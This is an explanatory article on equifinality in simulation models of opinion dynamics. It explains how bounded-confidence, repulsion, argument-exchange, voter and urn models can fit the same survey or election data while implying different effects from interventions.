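# Equifinality in simulation models: why different mechanisms can fit the same macro-level data

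## What does it mean for several mechanisms to fit the same data?

In simulation modelling, equifinality means that several models, or several settings of one model, fit the same data equally well. Researchers encounter it when they try to infer the process behind an overall pattern. Hydrologists have argued about it for decades, and it is just as much of a problem for people who simulate how opinions spread.

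The European Social Survey asks whether European unification has already gone too far or should go further, on a whole-number scale from 0 (gone too far) to 10 (go further). *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), uses this question as an example of how researchers measure opinions. Suppose that in one country the answers cluster around 2 and 8. Perhaps people started out all over the scale but discussed the matter only with those who already half agreed with them, and neighbouring views merged until two camps remained, too far apart to talk. Or perhaps people started out fairly close together but moved away from views they could not stand, and the survey took place while both sides were still moving towards the ends of the scale.

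Either process can produce a histogram of this shape, but they differ in what happens when someone at 2 meets someone at 8. Under the first, neither person's view changes, while under the second, both people's views harden. A government that paid for citizens' meetings to bring the camps together would waste its money if the first process were at work and make the division worse if the second were.

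### Models, levels and fit

An agent-based model turns an account like these into a computer program. The modeller writes rules for individual agents, gives each a starting state, lets them interact many times and looks at the resulting population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) traces the method to the 1970s and 1980s, when social scientists used it to study segregation and cooperation. The other main type of simulation starts from equations for the whole system, such as the equations from physical theory that govern the air in a simulated storm. An agent-based model has no such overall equations, only local rules for each individual.

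The rules and the individual agents' states belong to the micro level, while the histogram, the average opinion and the number of camps belong to the macro level. In computing terms, *A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems* (2013) describes micro-level properties as states and events in the program, and higher-level properties as sets or structures of those states and events. Macro-level properties leave out some micro-level information. For example, the histogram does not change if two respondents swap answers.

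Most rules contain parameters, which are numbers the rule leaves open, such as how far apart two people's opinions can be before they stop listening to each other. Calibration means choosing those numbers so that the model's output matches data. Fit is how closely the two match on a chosen measure. For the unification question, one such measure is the sum of the squared differences between the simulated and observed shares of people at each of the eleven answers. Validation goes further and tests whether the model represents its target well enough for a stated purpose, such as forecasting next year's histogram or describing what happens when a person at 2 meets a person at 8. A close fit to this year's histogram, reached by calibration, does not show that the model is good enough for either purpose.

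### The standard rules

The most basic bounded-confidence model comes from Deffuant and colleagues, who proposed it in 2000. Two people with opinions a and b meet. If the gap between them is no larger than the confidence bound ε, then

a becomes a + μ(b − a), and b becomes b + μ(a − b).

If two people's opinions differ by more than ε, neither changes when they meet. In the version of the model that *Overly determined agents prevent consensus in a generalized Deffuant model* (2016) sets out, the convergence rate μ is above 0 and at most 1/2. With ε = 2 and μ = 0.2 on the survey's scale, people at 4 and 6 move to 4.4 and 5.6. This shrinks their gap from 2 to 1.2, and each further meeting between them multiplies it by 1 − 2μ. At μ = 1/2, both move to the midpoint the first time they meet. The two always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the population's average opinion never changes.

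*Persuasion dynamics* justifies the bound on the grounds that people whose views are too far apart do not discuss them. Some versions require the gap to be strictly smaller than ε. This hardly matters when opinions can take any value, but it does matter when the starting opinions are whole-number survey answers and many pairs differ by exactly 2.

*The charm of independent voters* (2025) describes a run with 1,000 agents whose opinions start at random points between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.15 and μ = 0.2, they end up in three clusters, and repeat runs look much the same, though the cluster sizes are sometimes less even. With ε between 0.18 and 0.27 there are typically two clusters, and above 0.27 everyone gathers near 0.5. *Persuasion dynamics* gives a rule of thumb that the number of large clusters is the whole-number part of 1/(2ε). This puts the change from three clusters to two at about ε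 = 0.17 and from two to one at 0.25, close to the values above. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) explains that, in general, ε determines the number and size of the clusters, while μ affects how long they take to form.

Three other rules come up constantly:

- The Hegselmann-Krause model keeps the confidence bound but drops the pairwise meetings. Each person looks at everyone within the bound at once and moves to the average of their opinions.
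- The voter model, in its classical form, has only two opinions, such as yes and no. A randomly chosen person copies a randomly chosen neighbour.
- Under repulsion, which Starnini and colleagues call distancing, people move away from an opinion that differs too much from their own. Modellers typically switch it on only beyond a set threshold.

Even one person's change of opinion can fit more than one rule. Starnini and colleagues compare assimilation (moving towards a message) and distancing (moving away from it) with directional updating, in which a message from the negative side of a scale makes people more negative and a message from the positive side makes them more positive. Suppose someone at −2 hears a message at −1 and shifts to −2.5. This could be distancing, or it could be directional updating, in which case the person found the message persuasive. If the same person instead hears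 +3 and shifts to −1, assimilation and directional updating both fit, but distancing does not.

### From sea urchins to rivers

The word equifinality came to modelling from biology. In the 1890s the German biologist Hans Driesch found that a normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two eggs fused together. Driesch thought this broke the laws of physics and became a vitalist, someone who holds that natural science cannot explain life. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, called the phenomenon equifinality and gave it a physical explanation. The final state of a closed system depends on its initial state, but if an open system, which exchanges matter with its surroundings, settles into a steady state, that state does not depend on where the system started.

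In his simplest example, a chemical substance flows in at a constant rate E and breaks down at a rate k for each unit present. The amount Q stops changing when breakdown equals inflow (kQ = E), so it always ends at E/k, whatever the starting amount. In von Bertalanffy's equation for animal growth, the final weight likewise does not depend on the initial weight, and an animal can reach it along a growth curve quite unlike the normal one.

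In this original sense, equifinality is a property of the real system, which reaches the same end state from many starting states under one set of laws. But the chemical example also shows the problem for modellers, because measuring only the final amount gives the ratio E/k, not E or k separately. An inflow of 2 with a breakdown rate of 1 leads to the same final amount as an inflow of 10 with a breakdown rate of 5.

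Geomorphologists, who study landforms, adopted the word for a problem of this second kind. Quite different processes and histories can produce similar landforms, so the shape of a hillside may not reveal how it formed. The hydrologist Keith Beven later applied the term to models of rivers and catchments. *Equifinality and Flux Mapping* (Khatami, Peel and colleagues, 2019) dates this to 1975, with a fuller treatment in 1993. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) uses the term to mean that many models represent a catchment acceptably and cannot easily be ruled out with the available record. In one of the paper's examples, a soil acidification model was run with many random combinations of values for twelve parameters, and many different combinations gave good fits.

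Calling models "acceptable" is a weaker claim than calling them "equally good". One model will always score best on a given record, and a modeller who looks only for the best score will never notice the others. Beven replies that inputs and measurements contain errors, and that the best-scoring model may change when the calibration data change. He prefers to keep all the acceptable models and take them into account in predictions. He adds that where a river responds to rain in one dominant way, the ambiguity lies in choosing between representations of the river, not in the river itself. This differs from Driesch's embryos, where the equifinality was in the system itself.

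Agent-based modelers now mostly use "equifinality" as hydrologists do. *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, applies the term to different parameter combinations that produce similar summary statistics even though the underlying structures differ markedly.

### Parameters, models and starting points

Khatami and colleagues list six sources of equifinality in a model. One is the measure of fit, because very different time series can get identical scores. For opinion models, the sources that people most often confuse with one another are parameters, model structure and starting conditions.

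A single mechanism can fit the same data under different parameter values, which leaves only those values in doubt. In the Deffuant model, runs with μ = 0.2 and μ = 0.5 should settle into much the same clusters. An older example is Thomas Schelling's segregation model, in which agents of two colours move around a chessboard according to how many neighbours of their own colour they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) recounts that both strong and mild preferences produced fully segregated boards. We can therefore infer little about the strength of the agents' preferences from a segregated board.

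Differences between models go deeper, because the processes themselves differ. Khatami and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which Grayson and colleagues reproduced the same record of a river's flow using two different processes. In one, rain ran off the surface because it fell faster than the soil could absorb it, and in the other, because the ground was already saturated. The two accounts of the unification histogram also explain the same data through different processes, and this kind of equifinality makes the citizens' meetings such a gamble.

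Starting conditions are easy to overlook. If half the agents in a Deffuant model start at 2 and half at 8, with ε = 2, neither camp ever comes within reach of the other, so the two humps stay where they were however long the model runs. The model fits the histogram perfectly but does not explain it, because the modeller put the humps there. Ebel and Loague (2006), also cited by Khatami and colleagues, found a less obvious case in a small experimental catchment. They ran one model under five sets of initial and boundary conditions, such as how wet the soil was. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, all five sets scored between 0.66 and 0.82 for streamflow. But when the researchers compared simulated and measured water pressure at three places in the ground, four of the five scored below zero. The fifth had scored 0.76 for streamflow, which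 was not the highest score.

Khatami and colleagues point out that the line between a parameter and a model is blurry. In the rainfall model they use, one parameter sets how much rain the interception store can hold back, and setting it to zero removes the store from the model. Similarly, if ε in the Deffuant model is as wide as the whole opinion scale, everybody compromises with everybody and confidence is no longer bounded.

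### Equivalence and identifiability

Observational equivalence is stricter than equifinality. Two models are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probabilities to everything that could be observed, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. This is sometimes harmless. A Deffuant model with opinions from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25 is equivalent to one with opinions from −2 to 2 and ε = 1, because the second is the first in different units. Equifinality, by contrast, depends on the data at hand and on how much misfit the modeller accepts, and new data can end it. In the chemical example, an inflow of 2 with a breakdown rate of 1 leads to the same final amount as an inflow of 10 with a breakdown rate of 5. The second pair gets there five times as fast, so measuring the amount as it changes can distinguish them.

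A parameter or mechanism is structurally identifiable if perfect data of a given kind would be enough to determine it, and practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data people actually have are enough. E and k are structurally unidentifiable from the final amount alone, though their ratio is identifiable. A few rough readings taken along the way make both identifiable in principle, but a wide range of values may still fit about equally well.

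The convergence rate μ is similarly hard to infer. A single survey taken after opinions have settled contains almost no information about it. A series of surveys taken while opinions are still changing could help, but only if researchers also know how often people meet, because many small shifts in opinion look much like a few large ones. Philosophers call the more general problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence.

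"Alternative realisations" is a name for the same problem when a model is used to explain a pattern. A modeller may produce the pattern from a set of rules, but it may have come about some other way in the world. According to *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020), Macy and Flache, following the modeller Joshua Epstein, pointed out in 2009 that even a model that produces the pattern may have alternatives that also produce it. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adds that producing the pattern does not show that the mechanism is empirically valid either. These two doubts are separate, because a mechanism may have no known alternative only because nobody has programmed one yet.

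## Which different mechanisms produce the same opinion distribution?

Modellers have programmed many alternative mechanisms for opinion change, and *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) sorts most of them into three classes. In the first, connected people always move closer together when they interact, which typically leads to consensus. In the second, which includes bounded confidence, only people who are already similar move closer, and they typically form several clusters. In the third, people who are too dissimilar push each other away, and the population can split into two camps at opposite ends of the scale.

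Each class's typical outcome has several known causes, and some models can produce nearly all of these outcomes, depending on their settings. A researcher therefore can't infer the kind of influence from a survey alone.

### Consensus

The oldest explanation of consensus is averaging, in which each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to. Starnini and colleagues explain that this always ends in agreement if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others.

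A population can also reach agreement without anybody compromising. In the voter model, people copy a neighbour, and a finite population ends up unanimous because one of the two opinions eventually dies out by chance. In the majority-rule model, a random group of people meets and everyone in it adopts the group's majority opinion.

If 600 out of 1,000 people favour a reform at the start and all 1,000 favour it at the end, both majority rule and the voter model can explain the result. Majority rule with groups of three almost always produces it. A voter model where anyone can meet anyone produces it 60% of the time, because an opinion's chance of winning equals its initial share. If everyone had ended up against the reform, the voter model would still fit, since it gives that outcome a 40% chance, but majority rule would seem not to. However, the physicist Serge Galam also studied groups of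 even size in which a tie goes to the status quo. With groups of four, a reform then needs more than 77% support at the start to win, so 60% support leads to unanimous rejection. Changing the tie rule is therefore enough for majority rule to fit this result as well.

A consensus at one end of a scale is harder to get from averaging, because an average never lies outside the range of the opinions that go into it. Flache and colleagues show how bounded confidence can produce such a consensus. They put a few extremists with a very small confidence bound at each end and give the rest of the population, the moderates, a wide one. In some runs almost all the moderates end up at the same extreme, although the two ends started out equally strong. This happens when the moderates first gather in the middle, drift by chance out of reach of the extremists at one end, and are then drawn to those at the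 other.

Directional updating can also move a whole group to one end of the opinion scale, even if no one starts out extreme. When members of a discussion group already lean one way, they give each other more reasons to do so, and they all become more extreme. Psychologists call this group polarization, which can be confusing because the group ends up in agreement.

### Several clusters

Several mechanisms can keep opinion clusters from merging. Under bounded confidence, people in different clusters disagree too much to influence each other. Flache and colleagues point out that plain averaging also preserves differences if the social network consists of groups that are completely cut off from one another. In models of stubbornness, people do influence each other but remain attached to their original views, so each person settles on a trade-off between other people's opinions and their own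 starting position. If the starting positions were clustered, the final ones can be too.

Bounded confidence, averaging and stubbornness can all produce a histogram with three peaks. But putting people from different clusters in touch would have no effect under bounded confidence, lead to full agreement under averaging, and reduce the differences without removing them under stubbornness.

Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of culture gives a similar result for opinions whose differences can't be measured on a scale. Each person has a list of features, such as religion or taste in music. Two neighbours interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they agree, and one of them then copies a feature from the other. Neighbours with nothing in common never interact, so regions with separate cultures can form and last. According to *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (Peralta, Kertész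 and Iñiguez, 2022), the population goes from one culture to many as the number of possible values for each feature rises.

Bounded-confidence clusters are also fragile. *Individualization as driving force of clustering phenomena in humans* (2010) reports that when people's opinions change slightly at random, clusters move close enough to merge, and they always keep merging until a single opinion remains. Larger random changes restore variety but don't produce distinct groups. The paper instead attributes lasting clusters to individualization, people's wish to set themselves apart from others.

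However, a different form of randomness can preserve the clusters. Flache and colleagues describe a model by Pineda and colleagues in which people occasionally jump to a random point anywhere on the opinion scale. Those who land between two clusters help merge them, but those who land near one cluster join it, and the clusters survive if people jump at the right rate. Clusters that persist for many years are therefore evidence against bounded confidence with small random changes in opinion, but not against bounded confidence in general.

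### Two extreme camps

For a long time, the hardest pattern to produce was two camps at opposite ends of a scale. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, whose averaging models kept ending in consensus, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the divided communities that field studies had found. Plain bounded confidence does not solve his problem, because its clusters never leave the range of the starting opinions.

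Repulsion does solve it. Jager and Amblard (2004), in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*, took the idea from social judgment theory, a psychological account of persuasion from 1961. They gave each person two thresholds, u for acceptance and a larger one, t, for rejection. When people with opinions a and b meet, the first person reacts as follows:

- If the gap is smaller than u, a becomes a + μ(b − a), as in the Deffuant model.
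- If the gap is larger than t, a becomes a − μ(b − a), which is a move away from b.
- If the gap lies between u and t, a does not change.

Both people in a meeting follow the same rule. Jager and Amblard let opinions run from −1 to 1, started 400 people at random points and set μ to 0.1. With u = 0.4 and t = 0.6, the population split into two camps, one at each end. At these settings, people accept only opinions close to their own and reject those not much further away, so a random meeting often drives the two apart. Once someone is close to one end, most meetings keep them there, because they reject anyone nearer the middle and agree with anyone at their own end.

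The same rule also produces the patterns described above. With u = 1.2 and t = 1.6, nearly everyone finds everyone else acceptable, and the population agrees on a middle position. With u = 0.6 and t = 1.2, a central group forms as well as the two extreme ones, because people in the middle are pushed about equally from both sides. With u = 0.2 and t = 1.6, five groups form: one at each end, one in the middle, and one each near −0.4 and 0.4. A researcher who finds consensus or several clusters in a survey therefore cannot conclude that repulsion is absent.

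Even the size of the population affects the result. Jager and Amblard placed simulated people on a grid where each met only their four direct neighbours, and again found consensus, two camps and several groups. But when they increased the population from 2,500 to 10,000, the grid setting that had produced consensus led to opinions that varied smoothly from region to region.

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, looked for another explanation because experiments had given only mixed support for repulsion. In their model, people exchange arguments. Each person remembers a fixed number of arguments for and against something, and their opinion is the balance between the two. The simulation repeats the following steps:

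1. It picks a person at random.
2. It picks a partner for them, with a higher probability the more similar the partner's opinion is. This is homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people.
3. The partner passes on one of their own arguments, chosen at random.
4. The person adopts it and, if it is new to them, forgets the argument they have gone longest without hearing.

In this model, people who agree can still change each other's opinions, and nobody deliberately moves away from anyone else's. If two people are both mildly in favour for different reasons, each can give the other a new reason, and both may become more strongly in favour. If they only averaged their opinions, neither would change.

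In one run, Mäs and Flache gave each of 100 people five arguments for and five against, drawn at random from a pool of 60, so everyone started at the exact middle of the scale. Under averaging, bounded confidence or repulsion, everyone would have stayed there. Under argument exchange, opinions were spread roughly evenly across the scale after about 10,000 exchanges and formed two peaks after about 15,000. After about 30,000, almost everyone was at one end or the other, in two camps of similar size.

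The weak point of this mechanism is that it needs strong homophily to produce a split. Mäs and Flache varied the strength of homophily from 0 to 8 in groups of 20, with 500 runs at each setting. The run with 100 people used 9, at which people rarely talk to anyone who does not share their opinion. Every run below 3 ended in consensus, and one of the 500 runs at 3 ended in a split. Splits became more common as homophily got stronger. Mäs and Flache doubt that homophily is strong enough to explain the American divide over issues such as abortion, but they add that a split would need less of it if people also tended to ignore arguments they dislike.

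### The same split with and without repulsion

A lot can depend on which of these two mechanisms is at work. In a small example, opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (for), and a population starts in two mild camps, at 0.4 and 0.6.

Suppose first that people repel each other, so that when members of different camps meet, each moves away by a quarter of the gap between them. The camps start at 0.4 and 0.6, and the first meeting moves them to 0.35 and 0.65. Each meeting makes the gap 1.5 times as wide. The fourth would take them just past the ends of the scale, so they stop at 0 and 1. Repulsion begins at a smaller gap here than in Jager and Amblard's run with two camps, where rejection began at a gap equivalent to 0.3 on this scale.

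Suppose instead that people exchange arguments. Each person remembers five, and their opinion is the share of those five that are in favour. Someone at 0.4 has two arguments for and three against. They talk only to people in their own camp, and in each of two conversations they pick up a new argument against and forget one in favour. Their opinion falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0. In the other camp, people at 0.6 gain arguments in favour and move to 0.8 and then to 1.

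| Step | Repulsion, after each meeting between camps | Argument exchange, after each conversation within a camp |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.275 and 0.725 | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.1625 and 0.8375 | 0 and 1 |
| 4 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The second path is only one possibility. A partner at 0.4 also has two arguments in favour to pass on, and the argument that drops out may be one against. A conversation can therefore leave someone's opinion unchanged or move it back towards the middle. But once everyone in the camp is at 0, none of them has an argument in favour to share.

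Surveys before and after the split would look the same under both mechanisms, but a government should respond differently to each. Under repulsion, contact between the camps causes the split. Without contact, they would have stayed at 0.4 and 0.6, since people within each camp already agree. Under argument exchange, the split comes from people talking only to their own side, and contact can prevent it. Someone at 0.6 passes on an argument in favour three times out of five, and someone at 0.4 does so two times out of five. The citizens' meetings on European unification might therefore help if people exchange arguments.

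They would have to take place early, though. In Mäs and Flache's model, people at opposite ends of the scale cannot choose each other as partners, so once the split is complete, it is permanent unless someone else brings the camps together.

Mäs and Flache used this difference in a laboratory experiment with 96 people in groups of eight. Participants had to say where between two imaginary towns, A and B, a new leisure centre should go. Half of each group received two arguments for A and one for B, and the other half received the reverse. Each person interacted by computer first with the three others in their half, then with the four in the other half. Some groups exchanged only opinions, some only arguments and some both.

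In the groups that exchanged arguments, the two sides moved apart in the first phase, when people talked to their own side, and came closer in the second, when they talked to the other side. The groups that exchanged only opinions showed no significant change in the first phase and a modest convergence in the second. Repulsion should have driven people apart in the second phase, but they did not move apart in any of the three conditions.

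This is good evidence that argument exchange can push like-minded people further out. But Mäs and Flache made that easier by choosing the arguments so that a like-minded partner could never supply a new one for the other town. They also dropped six of the original 18 sessions, in which the arguments had failed to produce the intended starting opinions. Participants had little reason to dislike anyone, because they knew nothing about each other's background or group membership. Mäs and Flache accept that repulsion may still matter where people do have such reasons.

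Other mechanisms can also produce two extreme camps. The extremists with small confidence bounds who can pull a whole population to one end can also split it between both ends. Flache and colleagues note that a split is more likely when there are many extremists. This mechanism doesn't need repulsion, but it does need extremists at the start. Another possibility is biased assimilation, in which people readily accept evidence that suits them and look for flaws in the rest. Mäs and Flache point out that it shares a central implication with argument exchange, which is that people become more extreme when they talk to others who agree with them.

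The mechanisms may also work together. Mäs and Flache suggest that argument exchange could create differences in a population that starts out united, and that repulsion could take over once the differences are large enough to notice. In that case, contact would help at first and do harm later.

### Stable diversity

Real opinion distributions rarely look like any of these end states. Gestefeld and colleagues (2022), as described by Starnini and colleagues, examined answers to the European Social Survey and found hardly any cases of full consensus or a complete split. The distributions differed less from year to year than between countries or topics. They often had five peaks, especially on political questions: one in the middle, one at each end, and one between the middle and each end.

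*Generating Strong Diversity of Opinions* (Weimer, 2018) describes the target for modellers as a smooth, stable distribution that may have several peaks. Most of the models above don't produce one because everyone ends up at a few exact points. In Jager and Amblard's run with five groups, for example, the groups were in much the same places as the survey's five peaks, but nobody was in between.

The simplest way to keep a distribution stable is to make people stubborn, so that they settle near their original views. Another is to let people change their minds at random as well as under the influence of others. In the noisy voter model, copying pulls the population towards agreement, while random changes keep bringing back the losing opinion. Individuals keep changing their opinions, but the overall shares can stay around the same values.

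Weimer's own model combines self-categorization theory with a drive for uniqueness. According to the theory, people see themselves as members of groups and adopt the opinions typical of those groups. The drive for uniqueness keeps them from all adopting the same opinion. An earlier model by Duggins (2017) also produced realistic distributions, but Weimer objects that it needs a complicated set of inputs and at least one assumption with little support in psychology.

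Stubbornness alone cannot explain how individuals' opinions change. Starnini and colleagues report that in surveys that follow the same people over time, individuals frequently change their answers even though the overall distribution barely moves. If stubbornness were the only mechanism, everyone would keep the same opinion once the population had settled. Random changes and a drive for uniqueness remain possible explanations, as does stubbornness combined with random changes.

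### Vote shares

Election results are the other large source of macro-level data on opinions, and models in which people imitate each other have fitted several of their regularities. One is how a party's vote share varies between American counties. According to Starnini and colleagues, Fernández-Gracia and colleagues (2014) reproduced the distribution of these shares in the presidential elections from 1980 to 2012 with a voter model. Braha and de Aguiar (2017) explained similar data by combining imitation with influence from outside the population. The difference matters to campaigns because, if voters only copy each other, a national message can spread only through the people it first persuades, whereas outside influence can move voters in every county directly.

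Another regularity is the distribution of votes among individual candidates. Bernardes and colleagues (2002) reproduced results from Brazil by running the Sznajd model on a network in which a few people have very many contacts. In this model, two neighbours who agree can persuade the people around them, while two who disagree persuade nobody. But election rules also affect the distribution. Chatterjee and colleagues (2013) studied countries with open-list proportional voting, where people vote for individual candidates on a party's list. They compared each candidate's votes with those of the candidate's party and found a pattern that held across countries and years and depended heavily on the electoral system and voting rules.

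Brazil elects its lower house by this system, so a model of persuasion may match Brazilian results partly because of the voting rules. In Chatterjee and colleagues' data, the clearest sign of imitation appears among candidates with exceptionally many votes, who depart from the common pattern. Starnini and colleagues consider these exceptions consistent with cascades, in which early support for a candidate attracts more support.

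Modellers have also used opinion dynamics to account for single results, such as the Brexit referendum. A single result is a much weaker test than a distribution over thousands of counties, because almost any model with an adjustable bias towards one side can match one percentage.

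## Why do macro-level data fail to tell mechanisms apart?

Researchers run a simulation forwards, from rules and parameter values to results such as a histogram or a vote share. To learn how people influence each other, they have to reason backwards from these results to the rules. *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (Carrella, 2021) defines a simulation model as any function that turns a set of parameters θ into summary statistics S(θ), which are numbers that condense the output, such as the average opinion or the share of people who chose each answer. If the mechanism is also uncertain, it becomes a second input, and researchers want to know which combination of mechanism and parameters produced the observed statistics.

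We can work back from an output to the input that produced it only if different inputs lead to different outputs. Squaring turns both 3 and −3 into 9, so no measurement of the 9, however precise, can recover the sign. *On the parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models* (2016) states the same condition for agent-based models, that estimates can converge on the true parameter values only if the statistics and the parameters have a one-to-one relationship. Since most simulations involve chance, two inputs have "the same output" here if they give every possible result the same probability.

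Researchers lose some information when they add up individual responses. Ten people who each answer yes or no can do so in 1,024 ways, but the number of yes answers takes only 11 values, and 252 of those ways give exactly five. Wulkow, Koltai and Schütte (2022), in *Memory-based reduced modelling and data-based estimation of opinion spreading*, similarly treat opinion percentages as a projection of all agents' opinions onto a few numbers.

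The percentages of agents holding each opinion, recorded over time, can also contain information about the social network. If every agent interacts with every other, today's percentages are enough to predict tomorrow's, apart from chance. If the network consists of communities with few links between them, tomorrow's percentages also depend on which community holds which opinion. Today's percentages leave that out, but earlier ones partly make up for it, so including them improves the prediction. A modeller who finds this improvement in polling data therefore has some evidence of a divided network, though people who cling to their own past opinions might produce a similar effect.

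### Copying or local bias

Sometimes two mechanisms are exactly equivalent, even in data on individuals. Suppose the people in a district vote yes or no one after another, each influenced by earlier voters. George Pólya's urn, a simple model of this, starts with one yes ball and one no ball. Each voter draws a ball at random, votes accordingly, puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind.

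In the rival model, voters don't influence each other. Each district has its own bias p, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each of its voters independently votes yes with probability p.

The sequence yes, yes, no has probability 1/12 in both models. In the urn, the first voter draws yes with probability 1/2. Two of the three balls are then yes, so the second voter draws yes with probability 2/3. One of the four balls is then no, so the third voter draws no with probability 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. In the rival model, a district with bias p produces the sequence with probability p²(1 − p). Averaged over all values of p, this is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

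The same holds for any sequence of n votes with k yes votes. In the urn, the denominators are always 2, 3, and so on up to n + 1. The numerators for the yes votes are 1, 2, …, k, and those for the no votes are 1, 2, …, n − k, whatever the order. The probability is therefore

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

and the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all values of p is the same number. Since n!/(k!(n − k)!) different orders contain k yes votes, the probability of k yes votes in total is 1/(n + 1) in both models. With 100 voters, every result from 0 to 100 yes votes has a probability of 1/101.

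A researcher could collect every vote from a million districts, in order, and still have no evidence for one model over the other. The models' predictions differ only when someone intervenes. If the first voter chooses yes, the second does so with probability 2/3 in both models. In the urn model, this is because the first vote added a yes ball, while in the rival model it is because a yes vote is evidence that the district leans towards yes. If a campaign instead forces the first voter to vote yes, the urn still gains a yes ball, so the second voter's probability remains 2/3. In the rival model, a forced vote is no evidence about the district, so the probability is only 1/2. Paying a few people to declare their support early would therefore raise later support only in the urn model.

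A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on its order. Like the urn, any exchangeable process that could go on forever has a rival in which a hidden quantity varies and everything else is independent. This follows from a 1931 theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recall in *Do Finetti*. They define an intervention on such data as fixing one value and leaving the remaining mechanisms alone. Under this definition, fixing one person's vote has no effect on anyone else's. They also describe another urn, in which someone secretly swaps a ball after the draw. Here, though, the swap affects later draws, because the experimenter goes on adding balls to match what came out.

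Votes produced by copying need not be exchangeable. If each person copies the previous voter with probability 3/4 and does the opposite otherwise, and the first vote is a coin toss, then yes-yes-no has probability 3/32 and yes-no-yes only 1/32. A record of the order would therefore rule out independent voters with a fixed local bias, but the totals would not. Among three voters, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three yes votes are 9/32, 7/32, 7/32 and 9/32. Independent voters produce the same distribution if their probability of voting yes is about 0.82 in half the districts and 0.18 in the rest.

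The equivalence also doesn't depend on starting with one ball of each kind. *A Polya Contagion Model for Networks* (2017) gives the general result that the share of one colour settles on a value drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For one yes ball and one no ball, the curve is flat. If the urn starts with ten of each, most districts end up with a share between about 0.3 and 0.7. Local bias that follows the same curve gives the same results.

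Modellers have reproduced the distribution of vote shares across American counties with a voter model, in which residents influence each other. The same distribution could arise if residents never influenced each other but counties differed in p, the probability that a resident votes for a given party. However, a good fit gives this second explanation little support, because in large counties a modeller can match almost any distribution of shares by choosing how p varies between counties.

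### True and apparent contagion

Statisticians ran into this problem a century ago when counting accidents. If everybody had accidents independently and at the same constant rate, the number per person would follow the Poisson distribution. Overdispersed counts have more zeros and more very high numbers than the Poisson distribution predicts. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, explained such counts by assuming that each person has a constant rate but that the rate differs from person to person, which later statisticians called proneness. Eggenberger and Pólya (1923) assumed instead that one event makes further events more likely. *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016) recounts that both assumptions led to the same distribution.

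Statisticians came to speak of "true" contagion where one event really does lead to others, and of "apparent" or "false" contagion where differences between people or places only make it look that way. Feller, in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, sets out the mathematics. In a simple case, everyone starts with a rate of one accident a year. After t years, someone who has had k accidents has a rate of

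(1 + k)/(1 + t).

The rate falls gradually over time and jumps with every accident. After one year, half the people have had no accident, a quarter have had one, an eighth have had two, and so on. Greenwood and Yule's explanation gives the same fractions if each person's rate stays constant and rates across people follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one.

Following the same people for longer would not help tell the mechanisms apart. Under contagion, the formula gives a rate of 1.5 at the end of the first year to someone with two accidents and 0.5 to someone with none. Under proneness, the person with two accidents is also three times as likely to have another soon, because two accidents are a sign of a high rate. But a factory owner would need different advice depending on the mechanism. Preventing an accident now prevents later ones only under contagion, while moving accident-prone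 workers to safer jobs makes sense under proneness.

Feller credits the actuary Ove Lundberg with pointing out that a good fit by Pólya's distribution is not evidence of real contagion. He adds that none of the distributions then in use allowed anyone to conclude that a phenomenon was contagious. In his example, goals per football game look contagious either because each goal makes another more likely or because some teams are better than others. He suspected that the truth was usually a mixture of the two.

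### Parameters that only matter in combination

Pólya's urn also shows that different parameter values within one mechanism can be equivalent. An urn that starts with two balls of each kind and gains two after every draw behaves exactly like one that starts with one of each and gains one, because only the ratio of starting balls to added balls matters.

The convergence rate μ in the Deffuant model has a similar problem. Suppose two people within the confidence bound meet at random times, on average r times a year. Each meeting multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2μ. The number of meetings in t years follows a Poisson distribution with an average of rt, and averaging over it gives

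average gap after t years = starting gap × exp(−2μrt).

The formula contains μ and r only as a product, so people who meet ten times a year and move by μ = 0.1 have the same average gap at every moment as people who meet twice a year and go straight to the midpoint (μ = 0.5). After a year, the average is about 14% of the starting gap in both cases, but the individual pairs differ. With two meetings a year, 14% of pairs have not met and still have their whole gap, while the others have none. With ten small steps a year, most pairs have a little of their gap left.

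Surveys measure the spread of opinions across a population rather than the gaps between particular pairs, but the spread doesn't separate μ from the meeting rate either. If everyone is within everyone else's bound and each person meets r random others a year, the variance of opinions in a large population shrinks as exp(−2μ(1 − μ)rt). Ten meetings a year at μ = 0.1 therefore reduce the variance as fast as 3.6 meetings at μ = 0.5. The shape of the histogram may still differ as the variance shrinks, but fitting only the variance would not reveal this.

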